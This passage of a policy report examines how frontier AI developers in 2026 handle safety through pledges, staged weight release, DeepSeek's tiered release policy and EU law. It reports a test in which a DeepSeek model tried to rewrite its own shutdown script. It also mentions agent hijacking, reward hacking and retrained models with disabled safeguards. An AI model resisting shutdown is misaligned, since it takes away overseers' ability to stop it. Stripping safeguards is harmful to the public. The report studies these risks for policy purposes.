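The White House accord is more specific, and it includes Meta and xAI, two followers with poor safety grades. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call its commitments voluntary, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concludes that the United States is sticking with self-regulation. Beijing News' *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026) reports that the accord lists no penalties, though the signatories will meet regularly to work out standards. Those meetings may achieve more than the text because the companies can compare their actual practices.

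The Chinese convention described in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) is broad, covering security, making different companies' agents work together, and getting those agents into factories. The Dumfries House Principles, described in LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, came out of a meeting with King Charles III. The signatories LaCasse names are mostly companies that already had safety programmes.

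### Publishing weights in stages

Staged release has spread faster. Developers reported it for none of the ten model families from 2025, but Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

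DeepSeek went further on 3 December by publishing a policy for deciding which weights to release. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will rate each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
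| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Committee approval, and analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek will test every model without the filters that protect its own service. It took some of its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. The Future of Life Institute had given DeepSeek an F for safety frameworks in June, so a careless follower can adopt a norm within months, at least in its written policies.

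DeepSeek's tiers have a serious flaw because they rate a model relative to those already published. Once any developer publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can treat a slightly weaker one as L1, however dangerous it is. The least careful developer therefore helps set DeepSeek's standard. Tse and colleagues recommend the stricter approach of judging a model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and suspending release if it crosses a red line.

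DeepSeek has also set no numerical limits and not promised to publish its full safety analyses for L3 models. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts when needed. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, doubts that such promises will always hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

A test by Concordia AI suggests that publishing weights can affect the risk of loss of control as well as misuse. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and 12% with them. This is only one test, but it is the kind of evidence that Tse and colleagues found lacking when they left loss of control out of their framework.

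Many companies would resist a norm against ever publishing weights. In July, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely, as Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports. They accepted that altered copies are hard to trace or withdraw, but argued that defenders need comparable models. Several of them also profit when more people run models on their own machines.

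### Legal duties

The EU AI Act applies even to developers behind the frontier that would never sign a voluntary pledge, provided they offer their models in the EU. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate and run adversarial tests on their models, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Those that publish their weights are excused from some paperwork but not from these duties. Compliance requires staff and testing, and violations can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

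Following an official code can help a company show that it complies with the law, but the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says this is not conclusive evidence. Mistral signed the code in 2025 and Meta refused. The Future of Life Institute still found no safety framework at Mistral the next summer, although the company may have shown one privately to the regulator.

Chinese developers train their models to refuse what Chinese law forbids, which is good evidence that government requirements work, though the forbidden content is mostly political. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has called on developers and open-source communities to warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses, but its framework is not binding. In the United States, the government's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk left out open-weight models, The Next Web reported in the summer.

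These measures do little about a person who alters a downloaded model. Under the EU rules, someone who changes a model significantly can take on the developer's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The retraining in the "Deep Ignorance" experiments used about 0.06% as much text as the original training, so it would fall far below that threshold. A criminal would ignore the duties anyway. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Sites that host models can remove these versions, but people who have already downloaded them would still have their copies.

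### Why developers adopt some measures and skip others

Customer demand explains much about which safeguards developers adopt. A business that lets an AI agent read its email wants the agent to resist hijacking, which may be why GLM-5.2 did fairly well on the hijacking test but never refused to write attacks on software. Refusing other people's harmful requests doesn't attract customers. Casper and colleagues likewise find that private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models.

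Filtering training data takes little compute, but a developer that filters too much may end up with a model that scores worse than its rivals' in biology, and it may not find out until a long training run is over. Before accepting drawbacks like these, a company needs some confidence that its rivals will accept them too. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could give China and the United States that confidence. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it had excluded certain data from training without revealing the data it did use, but this still requires far too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

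Rivals can already share a lot without such proofs. Incident reports are the best thing to share, because a report like OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion can help another company secure its test environment without helping it build a stronger model. Warnings about reward hacking are nearly as safe to share, though fixing reward hacking also makes training more effective. Training on human feedback has the same drawback, since it makes models more useful as well as better behaved.

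Sharing tests requires more care because a set of hacking tasks that a computer can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning. A follower could train on it much as DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics. Developers could publish the method and some examples while keeping the hardest tasks with a trusted tester. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but not the text they had filtered out. That text would save an attacker a great deal of work in collecting dangerous material.

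### Whether a technique will reach the least careful developer

A safety technique that Anthropic and Google adopt may never reach the developer that matters most. One can judge whether it will by asking whether a company that cares only about sales would use it, and whether it would hold up against a user who wants it gone.

1. Could the company adopt the technique using public material and the staff it already has?
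2. Would it gain more than it loses, counting sales, delays and likely penalties?
3. If it skipped the technique, could outsiders tell, and would anyone with power over the company act?
4. If it publishes the weights, how much money, skill and data would the user need to undo the protection?

The company will use the technique only if it passes the first question and either the second or the third. The answer to the fourth shows how much protection is left once people can download the model.

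Training on human feedback passes the first two tests easily and fails the fourth. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data passes the first, and it does better on the fourth than anything else developers have tried at scale. It probably fails the second, because customers won't subscribe to a model for its ignorance of virology. On the third, outsiders can check whether a published model lacks the knowledge, so a government, a large customer or a site such as Hugging Face could make filtering a condition of doing business. Until one of them does, the least careful developer has little reason to filter.
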